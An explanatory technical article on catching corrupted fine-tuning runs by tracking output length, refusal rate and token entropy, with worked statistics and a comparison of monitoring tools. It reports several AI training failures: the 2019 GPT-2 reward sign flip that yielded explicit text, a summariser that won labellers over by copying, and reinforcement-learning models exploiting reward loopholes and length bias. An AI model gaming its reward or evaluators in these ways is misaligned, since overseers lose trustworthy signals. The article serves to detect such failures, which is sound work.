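# Output length, refusal rate and token entropy as warning signs of corrupted fine-tuning

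## Why a corrupted run can look healthy, and what the three numbers measure

Engineers can compute three statistics from a language model's answers while they fine-tune it. Output length is how long the answers are, refusal rate is how often the model declines to answer, and token entropy is how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next words. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, a summariser or a solver of maths problems. Sometimes a bug in the code, a badly chosen reward or a batch of mislabelled data trains the model to do something its designers didn't intend. The run may not crash, and the curves engineers normally watch, loss and reward, can look as good as they would in a sound run. Other warning signs that are easy to compute are therefore useful.

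### Fine-tuning in brief

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from that distribution and appending it to the text. Pretraining fits the probabilities to a very large body of ordinary text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them for a particular purpose.

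Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation. Engineers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model so that those answers become more probable. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its example answer, $D$ the training set and $\pi$ the model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, shows that lowering this loss amounts to lowering the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when the two agree. The supervised loss is therefore, up to a constant, a distance to the training data.

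In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers and needs no examples. It writes an answer to a prompt (a rollout), a procedure scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. When a prompt has a right answer, an automatic checker can score the rollout, for instance by comparing the last line of a solution with the known result. When quality is a matter of judgment, the scorer is usually a reward model, a second network trained on human choices between answers to predict which one people would prefer. In both kinds of fine-tuning, engineers save checkpoints, copies of the model at one point in training, so that they can test an earlier state or go back to it.

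A reward model is reliable only on text resembling the text it learned from, and training will push the model off that ground if higher scores lie there. The classic restraint is the KL penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on the modified reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}.$$

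Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\rho$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for an answer if the new model assigns it a much higher probability than $\rho$ does. Many recent recipes omit this penalty. Lambert lists those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source training tool, gives zero as the default for $\beta$.

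### Loss and reward cannot test their own objective

Suppose a tenth of the answers in a supervised training set are wrong because someone joined two files badly. The loss measures how far the model is from the data, so the model lowers it by learning to give wrong answers about a tenth of the time. Holding back part of the data for validation doesn't reveal the problem, since that part came through the same bad join.

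Reinforcement learning has the same gap. The reward curve shows the average score under whatever scoring function the code is running, so if that function is wrong, a model can score well by pursuing the wrong goal. In an extreme example, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier that estimates whether a review is positive as the reward and left out the KL penalty. The trained model's mean score corresponded to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment, so the run looked very successful by reward alone. But the model responded to three quite different passages of fiction with the same string of junk, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly".

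The loss in reinforcement learning is even less informative. In GRPO, the algorithm behind the Hugging Face tool, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's score enters the loss as an advantage. The advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, so advantages within a group average to zero. With the default settings (one update per batch of rollouts, no KL term), the logged loss reduces to minus the average advantage, weighted by answer length. If all the answers are equally long, the loss is zero at every step, whatever the model has learned. Otherwise, it mostly reflects whether the longer answers scored better.

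The loss and reward curves can still reveal a broken run, as when the loss shoots to infinity or the reward never leaves its starting level. Lambert remarks that a very large KL divergence from the starting model usually means a bug or a broken model. But the Hugging Face tool records the divergence only when the KL penalty is switched on, and it is off by default. The divergence also measures only how far the model has moved, not whether it moved in the right direction.

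Exposing a wrong objective requires a measurement that doesn't come from that objective, and even human evaluation can fail this condition. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The model had mostly learned to copy. On news, it lifted whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. The team had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and they suspect that labellers worked fast by checking whether a summary was a copy and choosing it if so. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, adds that the researchers themselves disagreed with the labellers and thought the reference summaries were better. The final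 evaluation used the same pool of labellers as the training, so the same shortcut affected its results. Ziegler and colleagues concede that a good result of this kind shows that the model has fitted the human reward, but not whether that reward captures what anyone cares about.

### The sign flip of 2019

The same paper and post describe a much worse failure, which is now the standard example of a corrupted run that produced fluent text.

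The task was to continue a passage from a novel in a positive and happy tone. Labellers saw an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best one. They were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. A reward model was trained on these choices, and the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was trained against that reward model.

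Then someone tidied the code. The refactor introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. By the authors' account, that mistake alone would usually have led to incoherent text, which a person would spot at once. This time the bug reversed the KL penalty as well, and training produced a model that pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. (Neither the paper nor the post prints the faulty code, so how the two flips combined is not public. The outcome is: the pull towards fluent English survived and the direction of the reward did not.)

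The special clause in the labelling instructions made explicit sexual content the lowest-scoring thing GPT-2 could write. The model quickly learned to write only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The paper calls the bug remarkable because the output was "maximally bad" rather than gibberish.

The authors were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished. They later suggested something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to halt production, so that any labeller could stop a bad run. This assumes that labellers see the model's output during training. One version of the team's set-up sent them fresh samples throughout the run, but the authors don't say which version had the bug.

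The paper doesn't report what the dashboards showed that night. The quantity that the algorithm was maximising presumably rose, as it does in any run that works. A plot of the reward model's raw score, taken before the flipped sign was applied, would have fallen steeply and revealed the error. Training still pulled the model towards natural language, so there is no particular reason to expect the very large KL divergence that signals a broken model.

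### What length, refusals and entropy would have shown

Output length is the average number of tokens in an answer. In the 2019 run it could not change, because the designers had fixed every continuation at 24 tokens. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a line-by-line reproduction of OpenAI's released code, confirms that the program kept sampling up to the fixed length even when the model produced an end-of-text token. The code then cut each continuation at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation with no full stop in that range. Length measured after the cut therefore had only nine possible values and showed little beyond where a sentence ended. In a modern run, the model decides when to stop, so length can change, and it is very easy to log. The Hugging Face tool records the mean, minimum and maximum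 by default, along with the truncation rate, which is the share of answers that reached the maximum permitted length before they were finished.

Refusal rate is the share of prompts in a stated set that the model declines to answer. For GPT-2, it would have been zero before the bug, during it and after the fix, because the model was continuing passages of fiction, which aren't requests, and nobody had trained it to decline anything. In a present-day assistant, the same bug might well lower the rate, since developers usually reward an assistant for declining dangerous requests, and a reversed reward should teach it to comply. Refusal rate takes the most work to measure of the three numbers. Someone has to choose the prompts, have each checkpoint answer them, and decide which answers count as refusals, either by matching phrases or by asking another model. The Hugging Face tool doesn't log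 it by default, so a team has to build the measurement itself.

Token entropy is the average uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution along its own answers. At a single position it is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $p(v)$ is the probability that $v$ comes next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of 0 there, and one that is torn evenly between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.69. The ceiling for GPT-2, with its 50,257 tokens all equally likely, is about 10.8. Averaging over all positions in all answers gives the number to plot. In reinforcement learning it is cheap, because the trainer has to compute the model's probabilities for its update anyway, and the Hugging Face tool logs it by default.

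The 2019 paper reports no entropy for the faulty run. It could have been measured, since Weights & Biases' *Regression Report*, a comparison of later runs of the released code, includes policy entropy among its metrics. But it isn't obvious whether entropy would have risen or fallen. A model that writes about only one subject has fewer words to choose from, which should lower entropy somewhat. A model that has correctly learned to be cheerful has narrowed its choices too, and the KL penalty, which according to Ziegler and colleagues also acts as an entropy bonus, would have limited the fall in both cases. My guess is that entropy would have declined modestly, too little to alarm anyone.

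The gibberish run without a KL penalty is better evidence that entropy can serve as a warning sign, though the evidence is limited. For each of the three published passages, the run gave the same continuation twice, as expected from a distribution with almost no uncertainty. But a variant of the run with an explicit bonus that aimed to hold entropy at 30 nats still produced gibberish. If that figure covers the whole 24-token continuation, the target was 1.25 nats per token, which is well above zero. Entropy can therefore look healthy even when the output is plainly not English.

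Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the companion tool for supervised fine-tuning, also logs entropy, but it measures the model's uncertainty over the tokens of the training text. The model writes no answers during this kind of training, so there are no output lengths, refusals or output entropy to record. To get any of the three numbers, engineers have to have a checkpoint answer prompts. This takes minutes of computing rather than days, but someone has to set it up.

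In the field's most famous corrupted run, from 2019, output length was fixed, there were no refusals, and we don't know how entropy behaved. Counting how often each word appeared would probably have caught the fault, because sexually explicit text uses different words from a cheerful passage in a novel. Word counts are therefore worth tracking alongside entropy, which is a closely related measure. Reading five samples would certainly have caught the fault. The 2019 set-up was unusual in how little these statistics could reveal. Present-day models choose their own output length, decline some requests, and write answers long enough for entropy to drift considerably, so a fault can affect these numbers in more ways. The practical question is which corruptions change the numbers, in which direction, and which corruptions change none of them.

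## Setting up the measurement: prompts, baseline and alarm thresholds

A jump in output length or refusals is evidence about the model only if nothing else explains it. Often the prompts got harder, someone lowered the sampling temperature, or the sample was so small that the jump was due to chance. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, mentions an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500. With 36 answers, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so two models a few points apart will often swap places.

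### Choosing the prompts

In reinforcement learning, rollouts are the easiest answers to measure because training already produces a batch of them at every step. But the prompts change during the run. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens on easy maths problems and 900 on hard ones, and the training schedule raises the share of hard problems from 20% to 60%. Average length rises by 57%, from 420 to 660 tokens, even though the model answers each kind of problem exactly as before.

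Some recipes change the prompt mix automatically by discarding prompts on which every answer earns the same reward. As the model improves, the easy prompts drop out. TRL, the Hugging Face library that contains the GRPO and SFT trainers, logs the share of rollouts that come from prompts with identical rewards for every answer, so a team can at least see this happening.

A batch of rollouts also contains less independent data than its size suggests. A batch of 512 may hold eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. With the illustrative spread and correlation used below, the batch's average length would have a standard deviation of about 7% from chance alone. Rollout statistics are still worth plotting because they arrive at every step and require no extra sampling, but they are better suited to detecting large, sudden changes.

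For anything subtler, a team needs a prompt panel, a fixed set of prompts that every checkpoint answers. If each training step uses 512 rollouts, running a panel of 1,110 prompts every 50 steps adds about 4% more generation. The developer of trainsafe, a small open-source tool that runs prompts on each checkpoint, estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 20 seconds to generate five answers of up to 256 tokens. At that rate, 1,110 answers would take between 37 and 74 minutes, though software that processes many prompts in parallel takes far less time.

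The prompt panel should test what the model must still be able to do as well as what it is being fine-tuned to do. To measure refusals, it should include at least one set of harmless requests and one of requests the model ought to decline, with a separate refusal rate for each set. Suppose a panel has 500 prompts of each kind. If refusals of harmless requests rise from 2% to 6% and refusals of harmful ones fall from 90% to 86%, the model has become worse on both kinds, but the overall refusal rate stays at 46%.

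The panel also has to stay out of the training data, and its measurements are best kept out of the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that metrics used as stopping signals or loss terms come under optimisation pressure and so become unreliable, an instance of Goodhart's law. This pressure is much weaker for stopping signals than for loss terms. A length term in the loss puts pressure on the model at every step, while a length alarm that only stops runs does so through the engineers' choices. If they abandon each run that trips the alarm and keep adjusting until one passes, they have selected that run because it passes.

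### Freezing everything except the model

Four settings can each imitate a corrupted run: the decoding temperature, the chat template, the system prompt and the length cap.

Temperature controls how sharply the sampler favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives one token 80% and another 20%, the entropy at that position is 0.50 nats at $T=1$. At $T=0.7$ the probabilities become 88% and 12% and the entropy falls to 0.37, a drop of about a quarter with no change in the model's weights. Some programs compute entropy before this rescaling and some after it, so a software upgrade can produce the same drop. A lower temperature also changes which answers are sampled, and therefore their lengths and the refusal rate on borderline prompts.

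The chat template marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A model that learned to stop at one end marker may not stop if a new template uses a different one, and its answers then run to the length cap. The system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's message. Adding "be concise" to it shortens answers, and adding a paragraph on safety will probably raise the refusal rate.

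Changing the length cap changes the length metrics even if the model stays the same. Suppose answers have a median of 400 tokens and the logarithm of their length has a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.6. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, the average length is about 459 and the truncation rate is 6%. If someone halves the cap to save memory, the average falls to about 378 and the truncation rate rises to 34%. On a dashboard, the model would seem to have become terse and to be finishing fewer of its answers. TRL also logs the average length of only the answers that finished before the cap. In this example, that average falls even further, from about 424 to 309, because the lower cap excludes more of the long answers.

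The engine that generates answers, its version and its numerical precision also belong on the list of things to freeze and record, along with the phrase list or judge model used to identify refusals. Hugging Face warns that the fast engine used for generation and the engine used for training can give different outputs from the same weights because they round numbers differently. Verma tells readers whose evaluation no longer reproduces to look first at the sample size, decoding settings and answer-extraction code.

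Rerunning the starting checkpoint through today's pipeline whenever a number moves takes little compute and covers the settings that nobody thought of. The checkpoint's weights haven't changed, so if its numbers have also moved, the fault lies in the measurement.

### What counts as normal

The simplest baseline is the model before the run. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide to monitoring, recommends measuring the distribution of output lengths on the supervised model before reinforcement learning begins, and investigating if the mean changes by more than 30% or the variance by more than 50%.

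It is better to compare output length with the length at the same step in earlier runs that turned out well than with the starting model's, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the model. A model learning to reason through maths problems may properly double its output length, and a comparison with the starting model would then raise an alarm in every successful run. Comparing with earlier runs requires several healthy runs of the same recipe with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the order of the data and the randomness in sampling.

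Several runs are necessary because a single one doesn't show how much healthy runs differ. The best evidence of such variation comes from runs that went bad. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning and at some point start to collect reward through loopholes. The step at which loophole use became dominant varied substantially between repeated runs as well as between recipes, so they set out to predict a distribution of onset steps instead of a single step. Length and entropy probably aren't much more regular, and refusal rates also vary from seed to seed.

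Differences between healthy runs limit how low the alarm threshold can be set, however many prompts are used. Suppose that healthy runs differ in average log length with a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 5%, and that a reused panel of about 240 prompts adds a standard error of 0.025. If the panel's error were the only source of variation, a 1% false-alarm rate would put the threshold at a change of about 7%. Including the differences between runs, with a baseline averaged over five runs, raises it to about 17%. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread, and correcting for that with Student's t distribution raises the threshold to around 30%. So von Csefalvay's rule of thumb looks reasonable for a team with a handful of earlier runs, though these inputs are only illustrative and he gives no derivation.

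Teams often have no healthy runs to compare with, so they use the first part of the current run as the baseline. This catches faults that begin later but can't catch one that was there from the first step, such as a reward with its sign flipped, because the baseline then contains the fault.

A baseline can be rolling, meaning the average of the last several readings, or frozen, meaning an early average kept for the whole run. trainsafe uses a rolling baseline for length so that legitimate learning doesn't set off alarms, but this also lets slow corruption go unnoticed. If answers grow by 0.5% per checkpoint, they are 65% longer after 100 checkpoints, but no reading is ever more than 3% above the average of the previous ten. rlwatch's *Detectors*, part of the documentation of a small open-source monitor for reinforcement learning, says that a rolling baseline "silently follows slow drift"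 and offers a frozen one as an option. It is easy to keep both, the rolling one to detect sudden jumps and the frozen one to detect drift.

### How many prompts a threshold needs

A threshold involves two error rates. The first, $\alpha$, is the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. The second, $\beta$, is the chance of missing a change of a stated size, and $1-\beta$ is the power of the test. For a refusal rate that goes from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of prompts that each checkpoint must answer is approximately

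$$n = \frac{\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}\right)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $z_q$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. With a two-sided error rate of 1% and a power of 90%, the two values are 2.576 and 1.282, and the square of their sum is 14.88. For a rise from 2% to 5%, the square bracket is $0.0196+0.0475=0.0671$ and the denominator is $0.03^2=0.0009$. The result is about 1,110 prompts.

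A panel of 100 prompts can miss a rise in refusal rate from 2% to 5%, even though it may seem large enough. At the 5% rate, a model will still refuse two or fewer of the 100 prompts about 12% of the time, so the increase would go unnoticed.

For length, it helps to work with logarithms. Lengths are lopsided, with a few very long answers, and on a log scale a 10% increase is the same distance, $\ln 1.1 = 0.0953$, whether the answer had 50 tokens or 5,000. The formula becomes

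$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)\left(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of log length, $\delta$ is the shift to detect, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the log lengths that two checkpoints produce on the same prompt. If the checkpoints answer different prompts, $\rho$ is zero. With $\sigma=0.6$, detecting a 10% shift then takes about 1,180 prompts. If they answer the same prompts and $\rho=0.8$, it takes about 240. This reduction is the strongest argument for a fixed panel, and it comes from comparing each prompt with itself, which removes the noise caused by some prompts needing longer answers than others.

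Reusing the same prompts helps less with refusals, because only prompts whose outcome changes are informative. For example, half of the original refusals might become answers while enough new refusals appear to bring the refusal rate to 5%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, would then need about 820 prompts instead of 1,110.

The table repeats these figures and adds a stricter version in the last column, which the next part explains. The inputs (the 2% starting rate, the spread of 0.6 and the correlation of 0.8) are illustrative, and a team should replace them with values from its own baseline.

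| Change to detect | Prompts per checkpoint, 1% error per test | Prompts per checkpoint, 1% error over 400 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals from 2% to 5%, different prompts | 1,110 | 2,250 |
| Refusals from 2% to 5%, same prompts, half of old refusals flip | 820 | 1,670 |
| Length up 10%, different prompts | 1,180 | 2,390 |
| Length up 10%, same prompts | 240 | 480 |
| Length up 30%, different prompts | 160 | 320 |
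| Length up 30%, same prompts | 30 | 60 |

A team that collects ten answers to each of 24 prompts learns nothing about other prompts, so it will miss a corruption that affects only medical questions if none of the 24 is medical. In theory, this method could match the precision of using 240 prompts, but only if the shift is the same on every prompt.

The average of the logs also changes little when a few answers become very long. Suppose answers average 400 tokens and 1% of them grow to 8,000. The ordinary average rises by 19%, but the average log length rises by only 0.03, equivalent to a 3% increase in length. So the truncation rate needs its own line on the chart.

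For entropy, each answer counts as one observation. An answer of 500 tokens gives 500 entropy values, but they are correlated because they come from the same text, so treating them as independent makes the error bars far too narrow. Averaging within each answer first, and then across answers, avoids this. Once a team has measured the spread of the per-answer averages, it can apply the formula for length to them.

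### The cost of looking 400 times

A 1% error rate per test can produce so many false alarms over a full run that engineers soon stop reading them. Suppose a run saves 100 checkpoints and the team tests four statistics at each: average log length, truncation rate, refusal rate and token entropy. That makes 400 tests, so a healthy run will set off four false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of a healthy run finishing without a false alarm would be under 2%.

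The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 400 tests then has a false-alarm rate of 0.0025%, the alarm threshold rises from 2.6 standard errors to 4.2, and the chance of any false alarm in the whole run is at most 1%. As the table shows, making each test 400 times stricter only about doubles the number of prompts needed, because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly.

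The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a milder correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Afterburn, an open-source tool that compares a model before and after fine-tuning, uses it. The standard version needs all the results at once, so it suits a comparison at the end of a run better than an alarm during the run.

Another approach is to raise an alarm only when two consecutive checkpoints cross the 1% line in the same direction. This reduces the expected number of false alarms over the run from 4 to about 0.02, but it delays the alarm by one checkpoint and lowers the power from 90% to about 81%. The calculation assumes that the errors at successive checkpoints are independent. They are not independent if the baseline comes from a single pass over the panel, which is a common shortcut. The random error in that pass enters every later comparison and can cause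 two or even ten alarms in a row. Having the baseline model answer the panel many times and averaging the results fixes most of this.

Control charts, which manufacturers developed to monitor production lines, accumulate evidence instead of judging each reading alone. The best known for small persistent shifts is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names among the classical methods for detecting change quickly. Let $z_t$ be the reading at checkpoint $t$, expressed as its distance from the baseline in standard errors. For increases, the chart tracks

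$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a limit $h$. A mirror-image sum watches for decreases. The allowance $k$ absorbs ordinary noise, and common choices are $k=0.5$ and $h=5$.

Suppose a fault moves the average by one standard error, which is too little to notice at any single checkpoint. Each reading adds about $1-0.5=0.5$ to the sum, so the CUSUM alarm comes after roughly ten checkpoints. A rule that triggers on a single reading three standard errors out has only a 2.3% chance of detecting the same fault at each checkpoint, and takes 44 checkpoints on average. The two rules have similar false alarm rates, once in 465 checkpoints for the CUSUM and once in 370 for the other, according to standard tables for independent normal readings. Tracking four statistics over 100 checkpoints would still produce nearly one false alarm per healthy run,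 so a careful team would set $h$ a little higher.

CUSUM's weakness in fine-tuning is that it adds up every small discrepancy, including errors in the baseline. If the baseline is off by one standard error, the chart will raise an alarm after about ten checkpoints of a good run. It will also raise one if training is meant to lengthen the model's answers and the team uses the starting model as the baseline. A team without a good estimate of the healthy path described above is better off with cruder rules.

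An alarm can have a warm-up period and a cooldown. The warm-up ignores measurements from the first training steps, which fluctuate as the model adapts to the new format. It should be short, because it also misses any corruption that happens in those steps. The cooldown stops the same alarm from repeating for a while, which makes it less annoying for engineers but doesn't make the first alarm more reliable.

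### What existing tools log, and what they leave out

The Hugging Face GRPO trainer logs length and entropy by default. It leaves text returned by tools out of its length counts, and an optional setting drops truncated answers from the entropy average. That setting should also stay fixed, since switching it on changes the entropy curve even if the model has not changed. Swift, another training library, logs the same length and truncation figures. None of these figures triggers a warning. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the announcement of a major release, says training is "still too often driven by vibes" and describes a plan to build warnings into the training loop. Its three sample warnings concern unused memory, rewards with no spread and overly large updates.

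Other tools do raise alarms, and they differ a good deal in which of the three numbers they watch.

| Tool | Output length | Refusal rate | Token entropy | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's GRPO trainer | yes | no | yes | logs only |
| Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026): Post-Training Toolkit | not listed | not listed | listed for PPO only | warns, can stop the run |
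| rlwatch | no | no | yes | warns |
| trainsafe | yes | no | no | warns, can stop the run |
| Afterburn | yes | no | no | reports after training |

The Post-Training Toolkit can be added to TRL with one line of code. Hugging Face's *Post-Training Toolkit Integration* lists the metrics it captures for each training method. These include entropy for PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewards, advantages, policy loss and KL divergence for GRPO. For supervised fine-tuning, the toolkit captures only loss, perplexity and accuracy, all of which come from the training objective. The sample alert reports a loss stuck at 0.693, the value that random guessing between two options would give. Most distinctively, the toolkit computes separate percentiles for different kinds of context, because Microsoft found that average entropy and reward can stay level while problems grow in the text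 that follows tool calls.

rlwatch started from the complaint that dashboards record a failing run but don't wake anyone. rlwatch's announcement describes a run that collapses into repeating one token while its owner sleeps, much as GPT-2's owners slept through the sign flip in 2019. The entropy rule, as rlwatch's *Entropy collapse* sets it out, skips the first 20 steps and then counts consecutive steps with entropy below 1.0. It gives a warning at 25 and a critical alert at 50, and it starts counting again if entropy recovers. By default the same alert can't repeat within 100 steps, and a run can produce at most 50 alerts.

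The long wait protects well against brief fluctuations. The fixed threshold of 1.0 is harder to defend, because it corresponds to an average uncertainty of fewer than three equally likely tokens, a level that some healthy models reach. The documentation advises users of such models to watch a few runs to find a baseline and then lower the threshold to 0.5, so the default doesn't remove the need to build a baseline.

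The published demonstration is an easy case. In rlwatch's *TRL + GRPO end-to-end (CPU, ~5 minutes)*, GPT-2 is rewarded for starting its answer with "YES", at a deliberately excessive learning rate. Entropy falls from 4.21 to 0.34, and the alert comes at about step 150, after 15 consecutive steps below the threshold, so the demonstration evidently requires fewer consecutive steps than the default. The tutorial calls the learning rate an order of magnitude too high, but the safe value it recommends is 2,000 times lower. It then treats a rerun without alerts at that value as proof of a "no-false-positive guarantee", which one run of about 200 steps can't provide. rlwatch's *Playbook* is more careful. It says that a steady drift in reward may be ordinary learning, and it tells users always to read the model's answers.

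The tools that put prompts to the model come closest to a proper panel, but their defaults are small. Trainsafe's developer built it after a fine-tuning run in which the loss looked fine throughout but the model ended up writing in the wrong language. Five answers are enough to notice that. For length, on the assumptions in the table, five reused prompts can reliably reveal only a change by a factor of about two, and five fresh ones a factor of about four. If the refusal rate on the panel had risen to 5%, all five prompts would still get an answer 77% of the time. The developer suggests using 15 to 20 prompts for a more reliable signal.

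Afterburn runs 60 built-in prompts through the original and trained models and compares answer lengths with the Mann–Whitney test. This test assumes the two sets of answers are independent, even though they respond to the same prompts. On the same assumptions as before, the smallest change that 60 prompts would reliably reveal is 21% with a paired test and about 53% with an unpaired one. Afterburn also reports a fall in "entropy" as a sign of trouble, but it measures the entropy, in bits, of the mix of reasoning strategies across answers, which isn't comparable with the token entropy that TRL logs.

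Refusal rate is missing from every row of the table. Even Afterburn, which includes a set of safety prompts, lists no detector for refusals. The publisher Manning's summary of a textbook chapter on GRPO recommends tracking reward, response length, accuracy and entropy, but also omits refusals. One likely reason is that these tools were developed around maths and coding tasks, where the model has nothing to decline. Another is that refusals take extra work to measure.

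Hugging Face's *Callbacks* documents a component that has the model answer prompts from the evaluation set at regular intervals during training, with fixed generation settings, and saves the answers to a dashboard such as Weights & Biases. A team can use its own panel of prompts as the evaluation set and then write only the code that labels each saved answer as a refusal or not and counts the refusals.

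## Output length: what makes it grow, shrink or run to the limit

Answers can grow longer during fine-tuning because the reward favours long answers, because an error in the loss favours them, because the model hasn't learned to stop, or because the problems need more working. A plot of average length looks much the same in all four cases. The team can use the same answers to tell the causes apart, but only if it records more than the average length.

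### Measuring length under a cap

An answer that reaches the length cap is logged at the cap's length, even if the model would have written more, so the logged average understates growth. The table doubles the model's natural length twice, with a cap of 1,024 tokens and the same illustrative spread as before (a standard deviation of 0.6 in log length).

| Median length without a cap | Logged median | Logged average | Average of finished answers | Truncation rate |
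|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 459 | 424 | 6% |
| 800 | 800 | 756 | 617 | 34% |
| 1,600 | 1,024 | 961 | 750 | 77% |

The first doubling raises the logged average by 65% and the second by only 27%. The average of finished answers rises even less. The median is exact until half the answers hit the cap. Upper percentiles show growth among the longest answers earlier, but they also reach the cap sooner. In the first row, 6% of answers reach the cap, so the 95th percentile already equals it. A sensible minimum is to report the median, the 90th percentile and the truncation rate.

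The cap also affects the reward, because an answer that breaks off before its final result usually scores zero. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters under a cap of 8,192 tokens. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, its accuracy under that cap rose from 39.3% to 51.7%. With 32,768 tokens allowed, its accuracy fell slightly, from 55.3% to 54.4%. The model had mostly learned to finish within the cap, which is useful, but it had not become better at mathematics. An engineer who tested it only under the training cap would have missed this.

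When the truncation rate rises, rerunning the same prompts with double the cap helps show why. If the model was still doing useful work, many of the answers should now finish. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tried this on a family of small reasoning models and found similar truncation rates at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Most answers that exceeded the lower limit also exceeded the higher one, so the limit wasn't the main problem.

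The same team found that its own length logging was misleading. One of its methods sampled 16 answers per prompt and trained on the 8 shortest, and the code averaged length over only those 8. Early in training, the method therefore seemed to shorten answers, but the average was lower only because it left out the longer ones. Length should be measured on everything the model writes, before any filtering.

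Right and wrong answers should be plotted separately, because they often differ greatly in length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 3,518 tokens when right and 11,519 when wrong on a set of 500 maths problems. It was right 83% of the time, so its overall average was about 4,890. If accuracy fell to 70% and neither length changed, the overall average would rise by 21%, and a length alarm set off by that rise would reflect only the loss of accuracy.

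Hard problems need more working and also produce more errors, so the gap doesn't show that long answers cause mistakes. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same prompt removes most of the effect of difficulty. The gap was also small for Phi-4, another model in the same comparison, which averaged 383 tokens when right and 406 when wrong on multiple-choice science questions.

### A reward model that favours long answers

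If the preferred answers in a reward model's training data tend to be longer, the reward model can fit that data well by giving longer answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning will then train the language model to write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of training came from length.

Llama models with 7 billion parameters wrote longer outputs after PPO training with a KL penalty on three datasets. WebGPT contains general questions with human preferences, Stack contains technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

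To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each bucket. The share of the gain that length doesn't explain is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_b w_b\left(\bar r_{\text{after},b}-\bar r_{\text{before},b}\right)}{\bar r_{\text{after}}-\bar r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward, $b$ runs over the buckets and $w_b$ is the fraction of all answers in bucket $b$. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 at matched length, a share of 2%. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is shaky, because answers had grown so much that few buckets held both old and new ones. A second run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave 15%, which is still low.

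They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks at nothing but length:

$$R^*(y) = 1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|.$$

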